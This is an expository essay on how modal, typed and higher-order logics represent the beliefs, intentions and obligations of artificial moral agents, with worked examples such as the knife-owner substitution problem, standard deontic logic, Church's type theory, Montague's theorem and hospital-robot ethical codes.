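# Higher-order and typed logics for the intentions, beliefs and obligations of artificial moral agents

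## Beliefs, intentions and obligations as relations to propositions

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) defines artificial moral agents by their ability to reason about concepts like obligation and to use that understanding to evaluate the world and guide their own actions. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build such programs, and logic is one of its main methods. Designers write moral principles and the facts of a case as formulas. A theorem prover, software that searches for proofs, then derives what the agent may or may not do. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* is a recent paper in this tradition.

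The method is attractive because each verdict comes with a proof that a person or another program can check, but the formulas are hard to write. Moral principles depend on what people know, intend and have promised, and first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is poorly suited to expressing these. Its quantifiers ("for every", "there is") range only over individuals, such as people, knives and trolleys. Modal, typed and higher-order logics can express more, but they are somewhat more complex and proofs in them take longer to find. The easiest way to see what they add is to start with the things that people believe, intend or ought to do.

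### Three sentences about a robot

Take a robot that helps on a hospital ward, and suppose that three things are true of it:

- The robot believes that the patient refused treatment.
- The robot intends that she recover.
- The robot ought to respect her refusal.

"Believes" here means only that the robot stores a piece of information and acts on it. Each sentence relates an agent to a content, which is what the robot believes, intends or ought to do. The third sentence has no "that" clause, but we can easily supply one by writing "the robot ought to bring it about that her refusal stands".

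*Propositional Attitude Predicates and That Clauses* gives the usual argument for treating the content of a belief or intention as a thing in its own right, to which the agent bears a relation. If Olga believes that Cicero is smart, and Gabriel knows it, then she believes the same thing that he knows. On the ward, the nurse may likewise know what the robot merely believes. People also talk about contents without spelling them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* has the example "Jack believes everything Jill believes", which can be true even if nobody can list Jill's beliefs. Philosophers call the content a proposition, and they call belief, intention and their relatives propositional attitudes.

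*Logical Foundations for Belief Representation* (1986), by the computer scientist William Rapaport, lists several practical reasons why machines need to represent beliefs. One is that beliefs can serve as evidence. If a system has the information that John believes something and that his beliefs are reliable, it can conclude that it should believe the same. Another is that beliefs help explain what people do, and this includes false beliefs. A system that stores only true statements about the world cannot record a patient's mistaken belief that her operation is tomorrow.

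Obligation fits less well than belief as a relation to a proposition, since it is natural to say that duties attach to acts. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) treats obligation this way, holding that an agent ought to perform the available actions that maximise expected deontic value, a measure combining how desirable the outcomes are with how likely they are. Most logics built for moral agents nonetheless apply "ought" to a whole sentence, as they do "believes".

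### The killer and the knife

First-order logic has two kinds of expression. Terms, such as "Moe" or "the owner of the knife", stand for individuals. Formulas, such as "Moe is the killer", are true or false. A predicate takes terms, not formulas, as arguments and yields a formula. So to write "the agent knows that Moe is the killer" in first-order logic, a programmer has to turn "Moe is the killer" into a term that names a piece of information, and let "knows" relate the agent to that information.

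Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) illustrate the problem in five lines in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. An agent *a* knows that the killer is whoever owns a certain knife, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe does in fact own the knife.

1. K(*a*, Killer(owner(knife))). Premise: *a* knows that the knife's owner is the killer.
2. ¬K(*a*, Killer(Moe)). Premise: *a* does not know that Moe is the killer.
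3. Moe = owner(knife). Premise: Moe is the knife's owner.
4. K(*a*, Killer(Moe)). From 1 and 3, putting "Moe" in place of "owner(knife)".
5. Contradiction, from 2 and 4.

All three premises can be true together, as they often are in detective work. The error is in line 4, but first-order logic permits that step because its identity rule lets two terms for the same thing replace each other anywhere. This is safe with "is taller than", but after "knows that" it can make a true sentence false.

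In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot with these five lines in memory could prove both that it must sedate the patient and that it must not. The naive encoding is therefore unusable, but there are ways to repair the example within first-order logic, such as naming that-clauses more carefully, as *On the Soundness of Bealer's Logics* (2020) does.

### Intensional, intentional, intention

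An operator here is an expression that takes a sentence and makes a new one. "It is not the case that" is an extensional operator because only the truth value of the sentence inside matters, so any true sentence can replace any other without changing the result. "The robot believes that" and "it ought to be that" are not extensional. Suppose "the staff respect the patient's refusal" and "it is raining" are both true. Only the first describes something that ought to be so.

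Operators like these are intensional, meaning that replacing a term inside them with another term for the same thing can make a true sentence false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* uses this as the working test. Everyone knows that the morning star is the morning star, but it took observation to learn that the morning star is the evening star. Similarly, 1 + 4 equals 2 + 3, but a small child may not know it. The same entry notes that first-order logic is extensional by design because it was developed to model reasoning in mathematics, where such substitution always preserves truth.

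Intensionality is easily confused with intentionality and intention because the words are spelled so similarly. Intentionality, with a *t*, is the power of mental states to be about something. A belief about dinosaurs has it, as do hopes, fears and regrets. An intention is one particular mental state, the kind that leads to action. Intensionality, with an *s*, is a logical feature of words and sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with the other two. "Intends that" is an intensional operator that reports an intentional state, in this case an intention. "It is obligatory that" is also intensional, though an obligation is not a mental state.

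### Possible worlds

If truth values are too coarse to serve as contents, contents must be something finer. In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that the intension of an expression is a function from each possible state of affairs to what the expression picks out in it. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures in the actual state of affairs but not in every possible one, so they differ in intension.

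Later logicians used the term "possible worlds" for the ways things could be. A proposition is then a function from worlds to truth values or, equivalently, the set of worlds at which it is true. Shapiro (2000), in *Propositional, First-Order And Higher-Order Logics*, gives a small example in which Tom and Betty share a car to work. Six sentences describe a given day: Tom drives Betty, Betty drives Tom, Tom is the driver, Betty is the driver, Tom is the passenger, and Betty is the passenger. Each can be true or false, so there are 64 combinations. Five obvious rules, such as that nobody is both driver and passenger, exclude all but two. Those two are the worlds of the example, and the proposition that Betty is the driver is true at one of them.

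For each agent and each world, there is a set of worlds compatible with everything the agent believes there. The agent believes that *p* if *p* is true at every world in this set. The set need not include the actual world, so beliefs can be false. The corresponding set for knowledge must include the actual world, because nobody knows a falsehood.

Run the knife example again with two worlds that agent *a* cannot tell apart:

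| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the knife | Moe | Larry |
| Killer | Moe | Larry |

The knife's owner is the killer in both worlds, so *a* knows that the knife's owner is the killer. Moe is innocent in World 2, so *a* does not know that Moe is the killer. In World 1, the actual world, Moe owns the knife. All three premises are true without contradiction, because Moe is the knife's owner only in World 1, and that does not justify substituting one term for the other inside an operator that also depends on World 2.

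A known weakness of the method is that two sentences true at exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, even if their wording differs. By Rapaport's stricter standard, a system that believes both that John believes *p* and that *p* is logically equivalent to *q* should not conclude, without further information, that John believes *q*.

Intention raises a similar problem for possible-worlds semantics. A patient can recover only if she has been ill, so she was ill in every world in which she recovers. If intentions worked like the beliefs described above, a robot that intended her recovery would also intend her illness. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds altogether and use rules of inference to fix the meaning of "knows", "intends" and similar terms.

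### Standard deontic logic

Obligation is treated the same way as belief, but with a different set of worlds. Some worlds are acceptable from a world *w*, meaning that everything obligatory at *w* holds in them. O*p*, "it ought to be that *p*", is true at *w* if *p* is true at every world acceptable from *w*. Something is permissible if it holds in at least one acceptable world, and forbidden if it holds in none. The world *w* may itself be unacceptable, because people break their obligations.

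The resulting system is standard deontic logic, the most studied logic of obligation and the one that later systems try to improve on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, it adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

- **K**: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*.
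- **D**: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If it ought to be that *p*, then it is not the case that it ought to be that not-*p*.

The logic also has a rule of necessitation, by which whatever it proves is obligatory. Axiom D depends on the assumption that each world has at least one world acceptable from it. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true at *w*, then *p* and not-*p* would both hold at every world acceptable from *w*. That is impossible, since there is at least one such world.

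Both axioms have critics. D rules out genuine moral dilemmas. If the robot has promised the patient silence and her doctor full disclosure, standard deontic logic cannot record both duties without contradiction. The objection to K concerns its use with necessitation. Since "if *p*, then *p* or *q*" is a logical truth, the two together make O*p* imply O(*p* or *q*). So if the robot ought to respect the patient's refusal, it ought to respect her refusal or sedate her. Defenders reply that this is harmless, because a robot that sedates her satisfies the second obligation and still violates the first. That is true, but a planner that looked for the easiest way to satisfy each obligation separately would need an explicit check that satisfying one did not violate another. Standard deontic logic also has no adequate way to express contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force because another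 obligation has been violated.

Another limitation of the operator O is that it is impersonal, meaning that O*p* does not specify who has the duty. Logics for artificial agents usually do specify this. In the calculus of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the obligation operator has four places, for an agent, a time, a situation and a content.

### Everything Ann promised

The apparatus so far handles the three sentences about the robot. It does not handle this one: everything Ann promised, she ought to do.

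A logic with operators can express that if Ann, the patient's daughter, promised to visit, she ought to visit, and that if she promised to telephone, she ought to telephone. It can include any number of such conditionals. But the general principle that promises ought to be kept needs a variable that stands for contents and a quantifier to bind it, which logicians call a propositional quantifier. Fritz, in *Propositional Quantifiers*, describes these variables as occupying the position of formulas, whereas first-order variables occupy only the position of names.

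The best-known language with such quantifiers is the theory of types that Alonzo Church published in 1940, also known as higher-order logic or HOL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church’s Type Theory* (2006) describes it as a logic of functions. Every expression has a type, which determines what kind of thing the expression stands for and what it can combine with. Two basic types are *i*, for individuals, and *o*, for truth values; a third, *w*, for worlds, is useful here. If α and β are types, then α → β is the type of functions from things of type α to things of type β. Church wrote this type without the arrow and in the opposite order. A property of individuals has type *i* → *o* because it is a function from individuals to truth values. A proposition, by the definition above, has type *w* → *o*.

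Church's other device is lambda notation, which makes names for functions. The expression λ*n*. 4*n* + 3 stands for the function that multiplies a number by four and adds three, so applying it to 5 gives 23. In the same way

λ*u*. Visits Ann Ruth *u*

stands for the function that returns true at just those worlds *u* where Ann visits Ruth, her mother. It is the proposition that Ann visits Ruth, and it has type *w* → *o*. Lambda is the only device for binding variables that Church needed. "For every *x*, *A*" abbreviates a claim about the function λ*x*. *A*, namely that it returns true for everything of the right type.

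"Promised" takes an individual and a proposition and returns a proposition, so its type is *i* → (*w* → *o*) → (*w* → *o*). "Ought" has the same type. With *v* as the actual world and *p* as a variable of type *w* → *o*, the reasoning runs:

1. ∀*p* (Promised Ann *p* *v* → Ought Ann *p* *v*). Everything Ann promised, she ought to do.
2. Promised Ann (λ*u*. Visits Ann Ruth *u*) *v*. Ann promised to visit Ruth.
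3. Promised Ann (λ*u*. Visits Ann Ruth *u*) *v* → Ought Ann (λ*u*. Visits Ann Ruth *u*) *v*. From 1, with the lambda term in place of *p*.
4. Ought Ann (λ*u*. Visits Ann Ruth *u*) *v*. From 2 and 3: Ann ought to visit Ruth.

The list of separate conditionals was a substitute for the step in line 3, which logicians call universal instantiation. *Possibility Semantics* (2024) gives the general form for propositional quantifiers, in which whatever holds for every *p* holds for any formula substituted for *p*, provided that no variable is captured. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) allows only another propositional variable in place of *p*, to block arguments such as Fitch's, which leads from "every truth can be known" to "every truth is known". Under that restriction, the principle would not automatically cover a promise with a compound content, such as a promise to visit and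 to telephone.

A propositional quantifier saves space and also lets the robot reason about promises whose content it does not know. Suppose the robot overhears that Ann promised her mother something, but not what. From line 1 it can still conclude that there is something Ann ought to do, and it can remind her to ask. No list of separate conditionals yields that conclusion, because the robot does not know which of them to use.

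The principle is too strong ethically. Ann might promise to poison somebody. She might also promise one brother that she will sell the house and the other that she will not, and then line 1 and axiom D together produce a contradiction. But the correction, that some promises do not bind, also needs a quantifier over propositions: ∃*p* (Promised Ann *p* *v* ∧ ¬Ought Ann *p* *v*).

Types also prevent a paradox that worried Bertrand Russell, who introduced an earlier and more complicated theory of types in 1908. Consider the property that holds of all and only the properties that do not hold of themselves. It holds of itself if and only if it does not. The paradox cannot be stated in a typed language, because a property that takes arguments of type α has type α → *o*, so it cannot be its own argument.

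### Three meanings of "higher-order"

Writers on moral agents use "higher-order" for at least three different things, and a system can have one without the others.

In its loosest use, "higher-order" refers to attitudes about attitudes. Rapaport points out that if I tell Mary that John thinks she dislikes him, then I believe that John believes that Mary believes that he is dislikable. Philosophers call this higher-order intentionality. To express it, a logic needs only operators that apply to whole formulas, including formulas that already contain operators. Standard deontic logic has such operators, although it has no quantifiers. One of its formulas is O(O*p* → *p*), which means "it ought to be that obligations are met".

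Logicians use "higher-order" in a stricter sense, for quantification over properties, relations or propositions. Shapiro's example is ∃*R* [Kinship(*R*) ∧ *R*(Lou, Stu)], which can be read as "Lou and Stu are related in some way that counts as kinship". The promise principle and "Jack believes everything Jill believes" are both higher-order in this sense.

The third use of HOL is to host other logics. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) defines the operators of various deontic logics as functions inside HOL, a technique called shallow embedding, so that existing HOL provers can reason in all of them. The embedded logic may be less expressive than HOL. Standard deontic logic, for example, remains propositional when defined in HOL.

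Many systems for moral agents are higher-order only in the first of these senses. A typical example is the calculus of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. It is a sorted modal logic, meaning first-order logic with labels for kinds of individual (agents, times, events) plus operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Any formula can go inside "knows", so the calculus can express beliefs about beliefs about duties. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also ask whether an agent would comply with a moral doctrine in every situation. Their calculus represents a situation by a formula, so the question needs a quantifier over formulas. The version they use does not support one, even though "formula" is among its sorts. A robot running on it could store that Ann ought to visit her mother, and that the nurse believes she ought to, but could not store as a single sentence that Ann ought to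 do whatever she promised.

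## How far first-order logic can go

A hospital that writes rules for its robots can often name every act the rules cover. Such rules need no quantifier over contents, and a first-order prover can do all the required reasoning. The usual example is from *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006).

### Two robots in intensive care

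Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1's patient is on life support and should come off it gradually as her strength returns. R2's patient is in fair condition but in great pain, and the drug that controls it is very expensive. Each robot could do one terrible thing. R1 could end life support to free organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the drug to save money.

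Bringsjord and colleagues compare four ethical codes for the pair:

| Code | What it requires |
|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end life support |
| J* | As J, and R2 ought to delay the drug |
| O | R2 ought not to delay the drug |
| O* | As O, and R1 ought not to end life support |

They also rank the outcomes. The best outcome is that neither robot does its terrible thing. Delaying the drug is bad, ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst. The purpose of the exercise is to have a machine prove that O* is the code to choose, even though this is obvious to a person.

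The original version used a logic of agency with separate operators for "the robot ought to see to it that" and "the robot sees to it that". *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) replaced it with standard deontic logic, which can be translated into first-order logic in a few lines. The translation treats possible worlds as individuals. Acc(*w*, *v*) means that *v* is acceptable from *w*, and each act becomes a predicate of worlds, so Term(*v*) means that R1 ends life support in *v*.

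- "It ought to be that *p*", at *w*, becomes ∀*v* (Acc(*w*, *v*) → *p*(*v*)).
- Axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, becomes ∀*w* ∃*v* Acc(*w*, *v*).

To prove that O* secures the best outcome, suppose that it does not and derive a contradiction:

1. O*(*a*). Code O* is in force at world *a*.
2. Acc(*a*, *b*) ∧ ¬Best(*b*). Suppose some acceptable world *b* lacks the best outcome.
3. ¬Term(*b*) ∧ ¬Delay(*b*). From 1 and 2, since O* excludes both acts from every acceptable world.
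4. Best(*b*). From 3 and the ranking of outcomes.
5. Contradiction, from 2 and 4.

The first-order prover Hyper found the contradiction in 2.596 seconds, and the program Pellet took 2.548 seconds. The other three codes do not ensure the best outcome. Code O, for example, allows R1 to end life support.

The theorem shows that the best outcome occurs in every world where the robots do as they ought, but not that they will do so. Bringsjord and colleagues filled this gap by assuming that the robots always meet their most stringent obligations. An engineer would have to establish that assumption separately.

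The hospital's codes are also unusually easy to formalize. Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being, covers harmful states of affairs in general without listing any. Bringsjord and colleagues write it with a variable *p* for states of affairs: if *p* would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that not-*p*. They concede that this requires a more expressive logic than their hospital example does. The principle that Ann ought to do whatever she promised also requires such a logic.

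### Propositions as individuals

First-order quantifiers range over individuals, but a programmer can include propositions among those individuals. McCarthy (1979) developed this approach for artificial intelligence in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*.

In McCarthy's notation, a capital letter marks a concept. "mike" stands for Mike, "Mike" stands for the concept of Mike, and "Telephone" is a function from the concept of a person to the concept of that person's telephone number. The term Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)) stands for the proposition that Pat knows Mike's number. A term cannot be asserted on its own, so McCarthy adds a predicate, true, to form the formula true(Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))).

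The premises about the knife, which led to a contradiction in the naive encoding, now look like this:

- true(K(A, Killer(Owner(Knife))))
- ¬true(K(A, Killer(Moe)))
- moe = owner(knife)

The third premise identifies a man with a man, but deriving the contradiction would require Moe = Owner(Knife), a false identity between two concepts. The identity rule of first-order logic therefore still applies everywhere without producing the contradiction.

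This approach requires McCarthy to add axioms. A function "denot" links each concept to its object, so that denot(Moe) = moe. Further axioms pick out the functions for which only the object matters. For example, if two concepts denote the same person, "Telephone" must take them to concepts of the same number. Each connective needs a counterpart that works on terms, with an axiom such as true(*Q*₁ And *Q*₂) ↔ true(*Q*₁) ∧ true(*Q*₂). Quantifiers are the hardest to handle. To form the proposition that all Mike's children share his telephone number, McCarthy needs a function "All", a second set of variables that the logic treats as constants, and substitution rules for those variables.

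McCarthy's main worked example starts from two facts, that Pat knows Mike's number and that Pat wants Joe to know it. Deriving from them that Joe will know the number takes about fifteen steps. McCarthy did not think people or well-designed programs would reason that way each time, and preferred to store the general fact that telling people things informs them.

McCarthy's notation can express distinctions that English blurs. Kepler knew that nine is composite but did not know that the number of planets is composite, although in 1979 the number of planets was nine. McCarthy can state both facts without contradiction because his notation has functions that map an object to a standard concept of it. A ward robot needs the same distinction if it knows of a certain man that he is allergic to penicillin but does not know that he is the patient in bed four.

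Bringsjord and colleagues recommend a similar encoding to readers who want to check the hospital example themselves. They turn "ought" and "not" into functions and add one predicate, T, that marks what the logic can prove. R1's duty under O* becomes T(o(r1, n(term))), which any first-order prover will accept as input.

### Quoted sentences

The other way to turn a content into an individual is to put the sentence in quotation marks. Perlis defends this method in *Languages with Self-Reference I*, subtitled "We can have everything in first-order logic!" The agent's knowledge becomes Knows(*a*, "Killer(owner(knife))"). The quoted part is a string of letters, so the formula contains no term for Moe, and the fact that Moe owns the knife does not let us substitute his name inside the quotation marks.

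A quantifier outside a quotation cannot bind a variable inside it, so Perlis uses a function, "concat", that joins strings. The claim that agent *a* knows who the killer is then becomes the claim that there is an *x* such that *x* is a proper name and Knows(*a*, concat("Killer(", *x*, ")")). If *x* did not have to be a proper name, it could be the string "owner(knife)", and the agent would count as knowing who the killer is when it knew only that the killer was the knife's owner. Perlis also uses "concat" to state general rules of inference, such as that anyone who knows a conditional and its antecedent knows the consequent.

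Finally, a reasoner must be able to remove the quotation marks from a true sentence. If the robot's belief "The patient is asleep" is true, then the patient is asleep. Adopting the obvious axiom, True("A") ↔ A for every sentence A, leads to inconsistency, because a language that can describe its own strings contains a liar sentence L, equivalent to ¬True("L").

Perlis replaces the axiom with True("A") ↔ A*. Perlis forms A* from A by pushing every negation inward until it stands next to a predicate, then changing each ¬True("B") to True("¬B"). If A does not mention truth, A* is equivalent to A, so the new axiom is equivalent to the old one. Perlis proves that adding the new axiom to a consistent theory leaves it consistent. For the liar sentence L, the theory proves both L and ¬True("L"). This is odd, but tolerable if "True" means something like "true on grounds that do not circle back to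 truth".

Perlis uses a conversation to show why a language that allows such sentences would be useful to a robot. Bill learns that John has been talking to Sue about him, and says that whatever John said was a lie. Sue replies that John told her she could trust what Bill says. Bill's and John's remarks are each harmless alone, but together they form a loop, which Sue could not have known in advance. A typed hierarchy of statements has to place one remark above the other, and neither order works. With Perlis's axiom, neither remark counts as True and no contradiction follows.

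### Montague's theorem

Truth is not the only predicate that gets into this difficulty. In 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that necessity and knowledge do as well. Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, gives a compact statement. Let N be a predicate of sentences, read here as "is known". A theory is inconsistent if it has all of the following:

- Robinson arithmetic, a weak set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers.
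- N("A") → A. What is known is true.
- A rule that leads from a proof of A to N("A"). What the theory proves is known.

Arithmetic comes in because numbers can serve as codes for sentences. By a method due to Kurt Gödel, one can then construct a sentence D that the theory proves equivalent to "D is not known". The rest is short:

1. D ↔ ¬N("D"). From arithmetic.
2. N("D") → D. What is known is true.
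3. ¬N("D"). If D were known, it would be true by 2, and then by 1 it would not be known.
4. D. From 1 and 3.
5. N("D"). From 4, since the theory has now proved D.
6. Contradiction, from 3 and 5.

A robot's designer cannot escape by leaving out arithmetic if the robot can name and join strings, because that is enough to build D.

Switching to attitudes that can be mistaken, such as belief, does not help either. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* cites Richmond Thomason's 1980 result that, under some plausible conditions, an ideal believer with consistent beliefs cannot believe Robinson arithmetic. The paper then proves a similar result for less-than-ideal believers.

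Obligation leads to a similar contradiction. Suppose a predicate O of sentences satisfies the K and D axioms and the necessitation rule of standard deontic logic, plus the principle that obligations ought to be met. We can build a sentence E equivalent to ¬O("E"). By the added principle, it ought to be that if O("E") then E. Since E is equivalent to ¬O("E"), that conditional is equivalent to E itself, so O("E") follows. But O("E") implies ¬E, so necessitation gives O("¬E"), which contradicts O("E") by axiom D.

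Montague concluded that "necessarily" should be an operator. An operator applies to a formula, not a name, so a formula constructed to be equivalent to its own non-necessity would have to contain itself. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, argues that operators are no safer than predicates. Adding the premise □(*q* ↔ ¬□*q*) to a modal logic in which necessity implies truth produces a contradiction. The derivation is correct, but it seems to refute only the premise, since modal logic never proves that such a *q* exists, whereas arithmetic does prove that such a D exists.

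Those who prefer predicates can either weaken the principles or keep them and restrict self-reference. Perlis takes the first approach for truth. McCarthy expected knowledge about knowledge to need similar restrictions, and compared them to the unintuitive ones that keep set theory consistent. Johannes Stern takes the second approach in *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic*, arguing that the theorem depends on a further, optional assumption, and that without it predicates can obey the full modal principles. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, thinks Montague's paradox has led philosophers to avoid predicates without good reason, but finds that Stern's version has trouble with claims about particular things, such as that the robot knows of Moe that he is the killer. Grim (1993) had already called the standard advice to use operators seriously incomplete.

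Petzolt is more pessimistic and holds that no repair so far is both consistent and satisfactory. Part of the argument is that theories of two notions can each be consistent on their own but inconsistent when combined. This should worry anyone building a moral agent, which has to combine at least knowledge, belief and obligation.

In practice most robots can avoid this problem, because constructing D requires axioms for taking sentences apart and putting them together. A theory that only names propositions and joins them with "And" and "Not" has no such axioms. Each of its names can stand for a set of worlds, as in modal logic, and the theory is consistent for the same reason modal logic is.

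### Ann's promises again

With propositions as individuals, the promise principle is a first-order sentence:

∀*p* (true(Promised(Ann, *p*)) → true(Ought(Ann, *p*)))

Ann's duty to visit her mother follows from the first-order version, as it did from the typed one. The two versions have almost the same form, but the first-order version uses "true" where the typed version applied each proposition to the actual world. The inference from an overheard promise is also valid.

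Programs could reason this way decades ago. In *Formalizing English*, Shapiro (1996) describes a session with SNePS, a system whose formulas are terms for propositions. He entered the statements that Bob believes anything Bill believes, that Bill believes whatever Kevin's favourite proposition is, and that Kevin's favourite proposition is that John is taller than Mary. When he asked what Bob believes, SNePS returned that John is taller than Mary. More generally, Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch write in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates* that treating a modal notion as an operator instead of a predicate severely restricts what a language can express.

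The typed version does better when the content of a promise is logically complex. Suppose Ann promised not to sell the house until she had spoken to every one of her brothers. In HOL, a lambda term names that content directly, and the principle applies to it. In the first-order version, someone must first supply doubles for "not", "until" and "every", along with their axioms. If the axiom for "every" is missing, the robot can record the promise and derive the duty but cannot work out whether Ann has kept her word.

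Types also have a drawback. Halbach (2020) points out in *Modal Predicates* that they separate propositions from ordinary objects, so a claim as simple as "only propositions are necessary" has no direct translation. A robot with one list of everything the nurse mentioned, including both people and duties, would have to split the list by type. Halbach also suggests that a propositional quantifier may be just a first-order quantifier over a second sort of individual, with a truth predicate applied to the variable wherever it stands alone as a sentence.

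### The same theorems with shorter proofs

That suggestion extends to all of HOL, given the right account of what its quantifiers range over. On the standard account, a variable for properties of individuals ranges over every set of individuals. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, on this account, no proof system can capture all the truths of HOL. In 1950 the logician Leon Henkin allowed models with fewer properties and functions, provided that every lambda term still stands for something. The usual rules of HOL can prove exactly the statements that hold in all of Henkin's models.

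A Henkin model is already a first-order structure with several sorts of individual. To translate HOL, make each type a sort and write Holds(*P*, *x*) where HOL would apply the property *P* to *x*. Then add two families of axioms. Extensionality makes properties identical if they hold of the same things, and functions identical if they have the same values. Comprehension supplies a property for every formula φ that does not contain *P*:

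∃*P* ∀*x* (Holds(*P*, *x*) ↔ φ(*x*))

Functions and relations have matching axioms. From these, one can prove in first-order logic the translation of every theorem of HOL. SNePS uses the "Holds" part of the device, storing "the elephant is bigger than the lion" as Holds(bigger, elephant, lion), so that users can write rules about all transitive relations. But without comprehension, "Holds" guarantees the existence of only those properties that somebody has named.

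A designer who chooses HOL therefore gets no extra theorems. The benefits are that comprehension is built into the lambda notation, that formulas are compact, and that some proofs are much shorter. How much shorter is clear from an example that the philosopher George Boolos published in 1987 under the title *A Curious Inference*. Let *s* be a function that leads from each number to the next. The premises, for all *n* and *x*, are:

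- *f*(*n*, 1) = *s*(1)
- *f*(1, *s*(*x*)) = *s*(*s*(*f*(1, *x*)))
- *f*(*s*(*n*), *s*(*x*)) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*s*(*n*), *x*))
- D(1), and if D(*x*) then D(*s*(*x*))

The conclusion is D(*f*(5, 5)), where 5 is short for *s*(*s*(*s*(*s*(1)))). It is obviously right, since D holds of 1 and of everything one can reach from 1 by adding ones. But *f* grows extremely fast. *f*(1, *x*) is twice *x*, *f*(2, *x*) is 2 to the power *x*, and *f*(3, *x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. Boolos showed that a first-order proof from these premises needs at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, which is too many for anyone ever to write down.

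The higher-order proof takes about a page. A number is called reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and the next number after each of its members. Comprehension provides the set of all *n* such that *f*(*n*, *x*) is reachable whenever *x* is. An induction inside another induction shows that this set contains every reachable number, including 5. So *f*(5, 5) is reachable, and D must hold of it. The short proof is also available in first-order logic if the comprehension axioms are added to the premises, so comprehension is what shortens the proof, whether the logic is called first-order or higher-order.

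Automatic provers for HOL can now find such proofs once people supply suitable shorthand definitions. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor, Steen and Sutcliffe, 2023) reported that the provers discovered the necessary lemmas themselves.

Boolos's function will not appear in any hospital code. The more modest, everyday gain for moral reasoning is that HOL already has a term for whatever Ann promises, however complicated.

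### Guaranteed answers and rules with exceptions

Another reason to use less than full first-order logic is that a prover may search forever when a conclusion does not follow, which is a problem for a robot attending a patient. A decidable fragment is a part of the logic for which some program always stops with a yes or a no. Furbach and colleagues expressed the hospital codes in one such fragment, the description logic ALC.

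Designers who work in HOL can keep some of this benefit. Benzmüller and colleagues note that simple modal formulas expand inside HOL into formulas of the guarded fragment, another decidable part of first-order logic. Provers such as Leo-III then pass the work to first-order and propositional solvers.

Even the promise principle can be expressed in a decidable logic. If the things people promise are treated as individuals, "everyone ought to do whatever they promised" means that the relation *promised* is included in the relation *ought*. SHIQ, the larger description logic that Hyper can decide, allows such inclusions. But "Ann visits Ruth" is then an individual with no internal structure, so a reasoner cannot infer from Ann's movements whether she kept her promise.

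Logic programs offer a different bargain. They consist of rules with a conclusion and a list of conditions, and a condition may be that something cannot be derived:

ought(A, P) if promised(A, P) and not forbidden(P)

Suppose Ann promised to poison somebody. The rule gives her a duty to do it until the programmer adds that poisoning is forbidden, which removes the duty. In classical logic, whether first-order or higher-order, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the rules contain no functions, they have only finitely many instances, so a solver always finishes.

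Several projects in machine ethics have used such programs. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya modelled trolley cases with programs that generate possible actions, discard those that violate a constraint and rank the rest by preference. In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built MedEthEx, which learned a rule from example cases about patients who refuse treatment. Under this rule, a care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit. MedEthEx gives each option a whole number from −2 to 2 for how well it respects the patient's autonomy, and two more for harm and benefit. It does not represent what the patient believes or exactly what she refused.

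## Typed modal languages for agents that reason about other minds

Some moral rules are directly about beliefs, and privacy rules are the most familiar. A life insurer's doctor needs to know about an applicant's heart condition, but the sales agent who handles the application should not find out. A program that applies such a rule has to represent who believes what.

Vincent Wiegel built software agents for an insurance case at Delft in the mid-2000s, working with Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst. *SophoLab*, Wiegel's 2007 doctoral thesis, treats such programs as laboratory equipment for philosophers. The experimenter builds a moral theory into the programs and runs them. If the theory cannot be carried out as a procedure, that counts against it.

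### From a privacy norm to a software agent

Wiegel specified the agents in deontic epistemic action logic, which combines three kinds of operator:

- O*p*: it ought to be that *p*.
- B(*a*, *p*): agent *a* believes that *p*.
- [*a* stit: *p*]: agent *a* sees to it that *p*.

Let *p* be the proposition that the applicant has a heart condition. With these operators, a norm of confidentiality for the doctor looks like this:

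B(doctor, *p*) → O¬[doctor stit: B(sales, *p*)]

If the doctor believes that the applicant has a heart condition (*p*), the doctor ought not to bring it about that the sales agent believes it. This norm needs operators for obligation, action and belief, because the obligation concerns an action that affects another person's belief. Moving the negation inside the action operator, as in O[doctor stit: ¬B(sales, *p*)], would require the doctor to keep the sales agent from believing *p*. The doctor would violate that stronger norm if the applicant himself told the agent about his heart.

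The software followed the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, an agent is a program that stores beliefs, goals and the plans it is carrying out. In Wiegel's version, a trigger such as a request for the medical file starts the agent's deliberation. Information belongs to a sphere, such as medicine or sales, and a matrix lists each role's rights. Unusually, the information is itself an agent, whose goal is to control its own distribution.

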